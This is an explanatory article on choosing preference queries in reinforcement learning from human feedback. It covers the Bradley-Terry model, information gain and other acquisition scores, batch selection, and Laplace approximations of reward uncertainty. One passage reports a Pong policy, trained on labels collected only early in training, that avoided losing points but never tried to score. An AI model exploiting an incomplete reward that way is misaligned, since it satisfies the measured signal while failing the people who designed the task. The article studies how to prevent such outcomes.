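# Query selection in preference-based reinforcement learning and the cost of estimating uncertainty

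## What is a preference query, and why choose it with care?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act well when nobody can write a formula for what acting well means. A person watches two short recordings of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, the program builds an estimate of what the person values, and it is then trained to behave in ways that score highly on that estimate. Each request for a choice is a preference query. Answering queries takes people's time, so researchers look for the queries whose answers help most, though finding them takes computation.

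In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program interacts with an environment. At each step it receives a state, which describes the situation (such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot), and outputs an action, such as a force for each motor. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. After each action the environment supplies a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for a little less, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a segment as a continuous stretch of a trajectory.

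All of this presupposes a reward, and for many tasks a good one is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward could be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but a policy can maximise such a formula without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers instead learned the reward from human comparisons. Judges watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose one, marked the two as equal, or marked them as incomparable. The researchers did not use the incomparable pairs. Judges took three to five seconds per answer on average. With 900 queries, in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

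Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from each clip's exact total reward, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much.

### The training loop

Most methods since then repeat the same cycle:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
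2. The program cuts segments from the stored trajectories and picks some pairs to ask about, within its query budget.
3. A judge labels each pair.
4. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action, so that its numbers reproduce the labels.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's numbers in place of a true reward.
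6. The improved policy goes back to the environment and produces new behaviour to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, so that training the policy did not have to wait for the judge. They also made queries less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. The reward model has to be usable from the start, but it also has to stay accurate as the policy reaches states no judge has seen.

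### From answers to a reward

To fit a reward model to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Let the strength of a segment be $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the sum of the model's rewards over that segment, and the formula becomes

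$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding the same constant to every step's reward therefore doesn't change any prediction for segments of equal length, so preferences alone cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

The program then adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

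$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big) \right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B, and one half for a tie.

Suppose the model assigns segment A a total reward of 3 and segment B a total of 2. The difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of about 0.73 that the judge picks A. If the judge does pick A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the judge picks B, it adds 1.31, and the gradient on the estimated difference is nearly three times as large. If the totals are instead 8 and 2, the predicted chance is 0.998 and the expected answer adds only 0.002, so it barely changes the model even though it takes the judge the same few seconds.

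Judges also make mistakes. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) multiply both sums by a temperature parameter. A large value makes the simulated judge nearly always right, and a value of zero makes every answer a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95, so one careless answer to an obvious pair distorts the learned reward less.

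### One bit at a time

Zhou and Biyik point out that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, while a reward model may have thousands of adjustable parameters. An answer also doesn't show which moments of a clip led to the choice. The label applies to the total reward over the segment, which in recent studies is often 50 steps long, and the model has to infer from many overlapping comparisons which steps mattered.

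There are, by contrast, far more possible questions than a person could answer. $N$ segments form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so a dataset of a million steps, cut into segments of 50, gives 20,000 segments and almost 200 million pairs. At four seconds per pair, a judge working without breaks would need about 25 years to answer them all. Zhou and Biyik allow 60 queries in their main experiments, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, allow ten. Budgets that small are unusual. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of comparisons, which is still a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

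A program can pick its pairs at random, which is the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat. In active learning, the program instead scores candidate pairs with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful an answer would be, and asks about the highest-scoring pairs.

### Doubt that labels can remove

The obvious rule of asking about the pairs whose answers the model cannot predict does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more information could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of someone who knows no Swahili and is unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle. The same person may be just as unsure whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, but no amount of study will help. This second kind of uncertainty is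 called aleatoric, and in preference learning it appears as label noise.

If two clips show a robot walking about equally well, a judge will waver between them, and a hundred further labels will only confirm that the split is even. A reward model may also predict 50% for two clips of behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data, but only because it lacks relevant data, and one label could correct it. The predicted probability is the same in both cases, so a single reward model can't be used to tell them apart. The program needs some representation of the other reward models that would also fit the labels. Kaufmann and colleagues name two main ways to get one, both of which add computation: an ensemble of separately trained models, or a Bayesian probability distribution over models.

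The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that apparent randomness may disappear once the learner has a richer description of each case. Similarly, in Atari games, Christiano and colleagues often found longer clips easier for human judges to compare, because they give context that a single frame lacks. Some label noise therefore comes from how researchers pose the query.

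### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the policy keeps acting in the environment, so each round produces new behaviour to ask about. In offline learning, the program has a fixed dataset of past behaviour and cannot collect more. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides a benchmark for the offline setting.

In offline preference-based learning, the behaviour is recorded in advance, but the judge can still answer new queries. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selects queries from a fixed dataset one at a time, using earlier answers to choose each one. Yang and colleagues do the same, then use the trained reward model to label every step in the dataset with a reward and train a policy on the labelled data.

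During online training, the policy can develop new behaviour, so it is very important that queries include recent examples. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. Offline learning has a different limitation, because queries can only cover behaviour that is already in the dataset.

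### Benchmarks and simulated teachers

Meta-World, D4RL and MuJoCo recur in the experiments. Meta-World tests manipulation with 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) gives success rate as its standard measure. D4RL tests the quality of the policies that algorithms learn from fixed datasets. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, so the algorithm has to combine parts of other journeys into a route. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the tasks usually called by its name test locomotion in simple simulated bodies.

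According to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), D4RL was still the default offline benchmark in November 2026, although its original datasets depend on unmaintained software. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert reference gets 100, and a good policy can exceed 100. Yang and colleagues also use this scale for Meta-World, so their Meta-World figures are not success rates.

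A policy can score well without a good learned reward. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero on the Meta-World "push" task, the trained policy still scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 using their learned reward. On "sweep", the policy scored 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with the learned reward, so "sweep" is a much better test of query selection.

In most of these studies, a simulated teacher answers the queries. This program adds up the benchmark's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that human input is too slow for testing many algorithms, and that a known reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the final policy does. Because a teacher that never errs is unrealistic, they also built versions that answer with Bradley-Terry noise, flip 10% of their answers, skip pairs in which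 neither segment shows the desired behaviour, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a segment. The two algorithms they tested coped with skips and ties but often did poorly when answers could be wrong.

Real people differ from these programs by more than noise. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the robot task, except on one task where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked judges to favour a robot that stood upright. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy, even though the screen displayed the returns. Results with simulated teachers are therefore good evidence of how fast a method recovers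 a hidden formula, but weaker evidence of how fast it would learn what a person wants.

### Two costs

Choosing queries well reduces the number of labels needed but takes more computation. The program must maintain its estimate of uncertainty, score a large pool of candidate pairs, and in many methods do both again after every answer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's training in their Atari experiments cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels, which took five hours, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those rates, a selection method that halved the number of labels would save $18, and it would lose money if it added more than that to the computing bill. If the labels came from a specialist paid ten times the wage, the saving would be $180.

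## How is the usefulness of a comparison scored?

The common acquisition functions all start from the same ingredients. Suppose the learner has $M$ reward models that fit the labels so far and counts them as equally likely. For a given pair of segments, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the rewards of model $m$ into a predicted chance $p_m$ that the judge prefers segment A. Write $\bar p$ for the average of these predictions, and

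$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for the entropy of a two-way answer, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, and zero when the answer is certain.

### Four scores

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, $h(\bar p)$. A learner that maximises it selects the pairs whose answers it can least predict, whether the uncertainty comes from the judge's inconsistency or from a lack of data.

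Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

Ensemble disagreement is zero whenever all the models predict the same probability, even if they all predict 0.5. Zhou and Biyik call it the most common uncertainty-based score, and attribute its popularity with neural networks to the amount of computation Bayesian methods need for models that large.

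Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward model's parameters once the answer arrives. Computing it from that definition would mean measuring the entropy of a distribution over thousands of parameters, before and after each possible answer. Fortunately, the parameters reveal exactly as much about the answer, on average, as the answer reveals about the parameters. The learner can therefore work with the two possible answers instead:

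$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which model was right. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) treats the second term as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference between the two terms as epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the score as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) and found clear gains over random sampling in both classification and preference learning. Information gain can also target other quantities, such as which policy is best. For a Gaussian posterior, a related method called D-optimal design scores queries from the covariance matrix.

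Volume removal treats the possible reward models as a region of space, from which each answer cuts something away. An answer multiplies the weight of every model by the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the total weight is 1 beforehand, it falls to $\bar p$ when the judge picks A and to $1-\bar p$ when the judge picks B. The expected loss is therefore

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p\,(1-\bar p).$$

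This formula uses only the average prediction, so for comparisons of two segments, volume removal ranks candidates in the same order as predictive entropy.

### An example with two models

With two equally likely reward models, the four scores are easy to work out by hand.

| Predictions of the two models | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
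| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Predictive entropy and volume removal each give the first three pairs equal scores, even though the learner would learn nothing from an answer to the first, while an answer to the second would nearly settle which model is right. Disagreement and information gain both rank the second pair highest and the first lowest.

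The last two rows have the same variance, but their information gain differs by almost a factor of two. With predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, either answer shifts the odds between the models from 50:50 to 70:30. With predictions of 0.99 and 0.59, the judge will probably pick A, which shifts the odds only to about 63:37. But there is a 21% chance that the judge picks B. B has a probability of only 1% under the first model, so this answer raises the second model's probability to about 98%, which is why the information gain is higher.

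When the predictions lie close together, information gain is roughly the variance divided by $2\ln 2 \cdot \bar p(1-\bar p)$, so it gives extra weight to disagreement about answers that looked nearly certain. This makes it sensitive to how the learner models judges' mistakes. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.94, and the gains in the last two rows fall to 0.10 and 0.14 bits. The last row still has the larger gain, but the difference between the two is half what it was.

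### Estimating information gain from samples

A real learner has infinitely many possible reward models to consider, so it draws $M$ of them from the posterior. Zhou and Biyik write the resulting estimate as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{y}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid \theta_m)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(y \mid \theta_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(y \mid \theta_{m'})},$$

where $y$ runs over the two possible answers and $\theta_m$ stands for the parameters of the $m$-th sampled model. This is the difference of entropies above in another form. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, each answer contributes $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$, and halving the sum over the two answers gives 0.53 bits again.

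The estimate approaches the true information gain as $M$ grows. With few samples it is too low on average, because a few predictions tend to miss some of the spread between models. An ensemble of three or five networks therefore gives only a rough score, but that may still rank the candidates usefully.

Most of the computation goes into drawing the sampled models and running them on the segments. Once the learner has the summed reward of every segment under every sampled model, each further pair needs only $M$ subtractions and a few logarithms. Linear reward models, which take a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features, need little computation because a single draw of the weights gives predictions for every pair. Other models don't have this advantage. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used a Gaussian process,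 which is a probability distribution over whole functions. To avoid having to sample it many times for each trajectory, they derived a formula that uses the predicted mean and covariance of the two trajectories' rewards.

### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal gives its highest score to any pair with an average prediction of 0.5, whatever the reason for that average. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query showing the same trajectory twice maximises volume removal, because all models predict 0.5 for it, even though the answer carries no information. The method still worked in earlier studies, they argue, because the search for the best query usually gets stuck at a more informative one.

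Volume removal can also favour comparisons between nearly identical options. In the researchers' example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal favours asking a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half of the range. But the person can hardly see the difference, so the answer will often be wrong.

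Information gain gives a low score to two clips that are almost alike, because its second term subtracts the expected noise in the answer. For such a pair, every reward model gives each answer a probability of about one half, so the expected noise is close to 1 bit and the score is close to zero. The highest scores go to pairs whose answer the learner cannot predict but which a person would answer confidently under any of the candidate rewards.

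Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain recovered the rewards in fewer queries on all four. It still needed fewer when judges could also answer "about equal", an option that prevents identical clips from being the best query under volume removal. They then recruited 15 people for simulated driving and object-tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned with information gain.

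Much of this advantage arises because the volume removal queries were hard to answer. In the simulations, judges made only slightly fewer mistakes on information gain queries than on random ones, and the study with people did not test random queries.

### When clips are too different

The Bradley-Terry model implies that answers become steadily more reliable as the difference in reward grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two items are so unlike that they have no common ground for comparison. Their setting is slightly different from reward learning over trajectories. Each item is a point in a space of features, the person's ideal is another point, and the person prefers whichever item lies nearer to it. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances from the ideal to the two items, the chance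 of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic and $\sigma_0$ sets the noise level.

This formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances. If the ideal is at 1 on a number line and $\sigma_0$ is 0.3, a person offered items at −2 and 2 picks the nearer one 95% of the time. For items at −0.1 and 0.1, this drops to 71% because the items are so similar. For items at −20 and 20, it is only 61% because both are far from the ideal and, in proportion, almost equally far. A learner that computes information gain with this formula will favour pairs at a moderate distance.

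### Building a query instead of finding one

Scoring a pool takes time in proportion to its size, and the best available pair may still be poor. The same researchers' method, Info-Synth, instead computes what the best pair would be. It assumes a Gaussian posterior over the person's ideal point and works in three steps:

1. It places the midpoint of the pair at the posterior mean, which makes both answers equally likely.
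2. It separates the two items along the direction in which the posterior is widest.
3. It searches over a single number, the distance between the items, for the value that makes answers most reliable.

By a rough calculation, the best distance of each item from the mean is the square root of the total variance. This distance shrinks as the learner's estimate improves, so later questions compare items that are more similar.

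When the learner can only ask about existing items, Nadagouda and colleagues compute information gain only for the fraction of pairs in the pool that most resemble the ideal pair. Taking the nearest available item to each half of the ideal pair works less well, because the two replacements may differ from each other in a different direction than the ideal items do. For data with few dimensions, they measure resemblance with the Hessian of information gain, which contains its second derivatives with respect to the query. This is a different matrix from the Hessian of a reward model's training loss.

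They tested the filter on stored human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For one person with 1,874 recorded comparisons, it predicted preferences about as accurately as scoring the entire pool and took much less time per query. Keeping 20% of the pool was faster than keeping 60% but needed a few more queries. In another test, Info-Synth tuned the three settings of a simulated robot's steering controller and reached lower tracking error than either random queries or a scored pool.

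These experiments provide stronger evidence for the savings in computation than for the theory of human reliability. They used no new human answers. In the controller test, the simulated judge's reliability depended only on the difference in tracking error, so dissimilarity in itself never made its answers worse.

Synthesis also requires turning the ideal query into something a person can look at. Any three controller settings yield a controller that can run, but an arbitrary list of trajectory features may match no movement that the robot can make. Searching over motor commands directly guarantees a possible movement but is slow. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, measured 36 to 146 seconds per query for this search on four simulated tasks. On a fifth task, with a robot arm, the search produced no queries in a reasonable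 time. In offline learning, the learner has to choose from recorded behaviour in any case.

### Why the ten best queries make a poor batch

Choosing queries one at a time means updating the model and scoring the pool again after every answer, while the judge waits. Most systems therefore select a batch of queries each round, which also lets several judges answer in parallel. The simplest way to form a batch is to take the highest-scoring pairs.

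Choosing the pairs with the highest individual scores tends to select near-duplicates. Two pairs that differ by a fraction of a second of video will have nearly equal scores, so if one ranks near the top, the other will too. In a pool of 20,000 segments, each segment belongs to 19,999 pairs, so pairs containing one strange clip can fill the top of the ranking. Adding up their individual scores counts the information they share again for each pair.

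In the two-model example, a pair with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 has a gain of 0.53 bits. Adding the gains of two identical copies gives 1.06 bits, which is impossible because telling two models apart takes at most 1 bit. The true gain from two independent answers is 0.74 bits, so the second answer adds only 0.21 bits.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum with the joint information gain of the batch,

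$$H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{b} h(p_{m,i}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy over all combinations of the $b$ answers and $p_{m,i}$ is the prediction of model $m$ for query $i$. Overlapping queries have correlated answers, which lowers $H$. The number of combinations doubles with every further query, so large batches require sampling. Checking every possible batch is out of the question, but adding one query at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

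The researchers demonstrated the problem in image classification, using a dataset of handwritten digits that contained three slightly noisy copies of each image. Choosing the ten top-scoring images in each round did worse than choosing at random, while choosing by the joint score still worked well. On the original dataset, choosing by the joint score took a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for choosing the top-scoring images.

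The joint score can still select near-duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which it picks similar points in a region with noisy labels, and attributes this to a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But repetition may be reasonable if judges' errors are independent, because a second answer to a noisy question is nearly as informative as the first. For a pair with predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, the first answer provides 0.12 bits and a repeat provides 0.10. The repeat is wasted, however, if the same person would make the same mistake twice.

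Other methods explicitly reward variety. Biyik and colleagues first reduced a pool of 500,000 queries to the 200 with the highest information gain, then chose a batch of ten from those. There are still more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from 200. They described each query by the difference $\psi$ between the features of its two trajectories and tried several ways to make the batch more varied. One, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries on the shortlist and drops the one with the lower information gain.

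Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours dissimilar members. Let $q_i$ be the information gain of query $i$, and let the similarity of two queries be

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical queries and near 0 for very different ones. In the simplest version, the score of a two-query batch is $q_1^2 q_2^2\,(1 - S_{12}^2)$. Two excellent but identical queries score zero. Larger batches use the determinant of a matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$, and the algorithm again adds one query at a time. The formula has a blind spot, since swapping the two clips turns $\psi$ into $-\psi$, and the same question in reverse order can then look like a very different one.

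On five simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each, the determinantal method learned fastest on four and successive elimination on the fifth. Taking the top ten came last overall. The reward functions were linear in a few features and the simulated judges never made mistakes, so the ranking may not carry over to neural reward models and people who sometimes judge wrongly.

All the batch methods took about three seconds per query, roughly as long as Christiano and colleagues' judges took to answer one. The single-query method took 36 to 146 seconds, but Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair because only that method had to synthesise its trajectories.

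### Bits per question and bits per minute

All these scores assume that every question takes the same effort to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* instead subtracts a penalty for that effort from each query's information gain. The learner stops asking when the best remaining query scores below zero, and the researchers prove that this is the right time to stop for a learner that maximises information gain. Someone still has to choose how many bits to subtract for each minute of a person's time.

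In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid that decision by dividing expected information by expected answering time, although the ratio alone does not indicate when to stop. They taught a program to classify words as positive or negative, using simulated annotators based on human data and response times measured with real people. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds, and the program needed 1,310 labels to reach 75% accuracy, for a total of about 95 minutes. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, and the program needed 468 answers, or about 51 minutes. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3 seconds, and the program needed 191 answers, or about 55 minutes. Ranking therefore required the fewest answers, but picking one word from four took slightly less time overall.

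## How does a Laplace approximation estimate reward uncertainty, and what does the Hessian cost?

Information gain and disagreement both require several reward models that fit the labels, but training normally produces only one. The Laplace approximation constructs the others from the shape of the loss around the trained model. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter moves away from its trained value, only values close to it fit the labels well, but if the loss hardly changes, many other values fit almost as well. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the method in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

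### From a loss to a bell curve

Let $\theta$ be the list of the reward model's parameters. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss on the labels plus a penalty on large parameters, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The penalty amounts to a prior belief that each parameter follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, since precision is the inverse of variance. Up to a constant, the total loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is then the negative logarithm of the posterior:

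$$p(\theta \mid \text{labels}) \propto e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}.$$

The setting with the lowest loss is therefore the most probable one, the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$. The rest of the posterior is out of reach for a neural network, because normalising it would take an integral over every possible setting of the parameters. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss with a quadratic that matches it near $\hat\theta$:

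$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\theta$. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Putting the quadratic into $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ gives the formula of a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{labels}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1}).$$

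With a single parameter and a second derivative of 4, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) points out that ordinary training already finds $\hat\theta$, so the only extra step is to compute and invert $H$. A learner can do this even for a network that someone else trained.

The Gaussian covers only the region around one minimum of the loss. A neural network's loss can have many separate minima with different reward functions, and the approximation leaves out all but one.

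### The Hessian of a preference

The Hessian has a simple form when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $x$ be the features of segment A, summed over its steps, minus those of segment B. The predicted chance that the judge prefers A is $p = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Differentiating the loss on one label once gives $(p-y)\,x$, and differentiating again gives $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. Adding up all the labels and the penalty gives

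$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

For each labelled pair, the outer product $xx^\top$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $x_j x_k$, adds precision along the direction in which the two segments differ. Its weight, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 when the model assigns both segments an equal probability of being preferred, but only 0.002 when it assigns one of them a probability of 99.8%. The second derivative does not depend on the label $y$, so the learner can estimate how much a question would narrow the posterior before anyone answers it.

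Suppose there are two features and $\lambda = 1$, so that both weights start with a variance of 1. The learner asks about two segments that differ by one unit of the first feature, $x = (1,0)$, and predicts $p = 0.5$. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

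The first variance falls from 1 to 0.8, and the second stays at 1. For any new pair, the predicted difference in reward has variance $x^\top H^{-1}x$. This is 0.8 for the same question again and 1 for the matching question about the second feature, so the learner should ask about the second feature next.

If the segments had instead differed by one unit of both features, $x = (1,1)$, the result would be

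$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.83 & -0.17 \\ -0.17 & 0.83 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the sum of the two weights falls from 2 to 1.33, while the variance of their difference stays at 2. The judge's answer is evidence about the two features together, but not about which one mattered. The negative off-diagonal entries reflect that ambiguity.

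These figures use the model's prediction from before the judge answered. Once the judge has picked A in the first example, the MAP estimate of the first weight moves from 0 to 0.40, and the model gives that answer a 60% chance. The weight $p(1-p)$ drops to 0.240, so the variance is 0.806 instead of 0.8. The change is tiny here, but every new label changes $p(1-p)$ for all the earlier ones, so an exact calculation has to recompute the whole sum each time.

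### Storage and inversion

With $d$ parameters, the Hessian has $d^2$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. The table applies these formulas to three models, assuming each entry takes four bytes. The small network has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output.

| Model | Parameters | Entries in the Hessian | Storage | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
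| Final layer only | 512 | 262,144 | 1 MB | 130 million |
| Small two-layer network | 5,569 | 31 million | 124 MB | 170 billion |
| Language model | 70 million | 4.9 quadrillion | 20 petabytes | $3.4\times10^{23}$ |

At 100 trillion operations per second, the first two inversions take a fraction of a second. The third would take about 109 years, assuming a machine could hold the matrix. Storing the Hessian takes four terabytes even for a model with a million parameters.

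Inverting the Hessian is therefore practical for a small reward network. The heavy computation comes from repeating the whole procedure after each answer: retraining the model, passing over all the labels to rebuild the Hessian, inverting it, and drawing sample models to score the pool. Zhou and Biyik avoid the full matrix by tracking a Gaussian over a much smaller set of combined parameters, and their method ran faster than a Laplace approximation over the whole network.

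With a linear reward, the learner can compute the variance for each candidate pair directly from $H^{-1}$ instead of sampling. Once it has $H^{-1}$, each pair takes about $d^2$ operations for $d$ features, so 100,000 pairs with 512 features take about 26 billion operations.

### What the cheaper versions give up

A neural network's Hessian has a term that the linear case lacks. Let $f$ be the predicted difference in reward between two segments and $g$ its gradient with respect to the parameters. One label contributes

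$$p(1-p)\,gg^\top + (p-y)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The second term can be negative, and a Hessian with negative curvature in some direction would imply a negative variance there. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops that term, which guarantees a usable covariance and loses little when the model predicts the labels well, because $p-y$ is then small. This amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near $\hat\theta$. The matrix is still as large as before. Daxberger and colleagues also warn that drawing parameters from this Gaussian and running them through the original, non-linear network can give poor predictions, which is a problem for acquisition functions that rely on sampled models. Using the linearised network for prediction too remedies this.

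A diagonal approximation keeps only the Hessian's $d$ diagonal entries, so the memory needed to store it and the time needed to invert it grow linearly with the number of parameters. It discards every interaction between parameters. In image classification tests, Daxberger and colleagues found it significantly worse than the next option.

Kronecker factoring treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with a product of two small matrices, one sized by the layer's inputs and the other by its outputs. In the small network above, the layer connecting the two sets of 64 units has 4,096 weights, so its block has 16.8 million entries, while the two factors have 8,192 in total. According to *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), the computation needed to decompose the factors grows with the cube of the layer's width,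 which is 64 cubed here, compared with 4,096 cubed for the full block.

The factored form is exact for one layer and one data point in a standard network. To use it for a whole dataset, researchers assume that the two factors vary independently, as *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) describes. In preference learning, the form is not exact even for a single query, because the label depends on the summed rewards of perhaps a hundred steps and its gradient mixes the inputs from all of them.

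Last-layer Laplace uses the exact Hessian, but only for the final layer. It treats the earlier layers as fixed features, so the reward is linear in the remaining parameters and the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the true Hessian. It therefore ignores uncertainty about the features. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) proved in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that restricting the approximation to any subset of the parameters never gives a higher average predictive variance than the full version, and that the gap shrinks as the subset grows. Their theorem concerns an idealised form of the variance for large datasets.

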